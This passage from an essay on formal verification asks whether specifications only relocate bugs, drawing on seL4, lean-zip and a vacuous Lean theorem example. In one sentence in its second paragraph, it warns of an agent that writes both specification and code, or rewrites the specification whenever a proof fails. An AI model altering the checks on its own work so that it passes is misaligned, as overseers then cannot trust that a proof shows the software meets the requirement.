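If most of these errors lie in the specification or its assumptions, a sceptic can say that verification has only moved the problem. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues (2012), in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, called specification "the new bottleneck". *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) quotes the view that "writing specifications can be as error-prone as writing programs" and provides some evidence, reporting significant bugs in the specifications of code that other people had already verified. Some of the required conditions could never fail because no run of the program could reach them. In another case, a faulty stand-in for a function hid a mistake in the specification. Krentsel and colleagues add that a proof of the wrong requirement is dangerous because it is persuasive.

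A specification can help even if it is as hard to write as the program. Suppose the specification and the program each misread the request 10% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. Both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. In the other cases with a mistake, they will usually conflict, the proof will fail, and someone can investigate. The Confidential Consortium Framework team found many bugs while writing the specification and comparing it with the code. If the same misreading affects both, the benefit disappears and the error rate could remain at 10%. This is a serious risk when one agent writes both the specification and the program, or changes the specification whenever a proof fails.

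The case for moving errors from the code to the specification is stronger when the specification is short and outlasts the code. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster while Lean rechecked the proof after each change. Nobody had to inspect every new version closely to know that decompressing a compressed file still returned the original. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, although other libraries were faster and lean-zip used more memory. People had to measure speed and memory separately because the proof covers neither.

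An explicit statement is also easier to dispute. The original lean-zip theorem states the 1 GB limit, so any reader can see it and object, whereas a limit like this could go unnoticed for years in ordinary code. A later version, which Lean presents, lets the caller set the maximum size instead.

Both sides can be right because they often have different specifications in mind. The sceptics' argument applies best to a full specification, which has to settle every case. A full specification of "remove duplicates" is longer than the program, and the contracts in SWE-PROOF are much longer than most of the fixes. The round-trip theorem covers a whole compression library in a few lines, but it is short partly because it leaves so much out. Fonseca and colleagues observe that specifications are often smaller and simpler than the code, and so easier to inspect, but they do not measure this. Moving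 errors from the code to the specification is probably a clear gain for requirements such as "decompressing restores the data" or "money cannot disappear during a transfer", but the gain is doubtful when the specification has to list as many special cases as the program.

People who know the subject can include requirements in a specification that an agent would miss, but writing them takes effort. Tolmach and Klaus say that experts spent years on the specification of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines with a full proof. An agent can draft a specification much faster, but someone with the authority to decide what the software should do still has to approve the choices in it.

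None of this helps if the reviewer cannot understand the statement, and even a very short one can mislead. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a study of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied a deliberately wrong step, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model wrote:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
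```

The symbol ℕ restricts x to whole numbers from 0 upwards. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption can never be true, and Lean can prove any conclusion from it, including a wrong one. A reader who checks only the equations would miss the mistake, because they match the original step. Asking for a value of x that satisfies the assumption would expose it.
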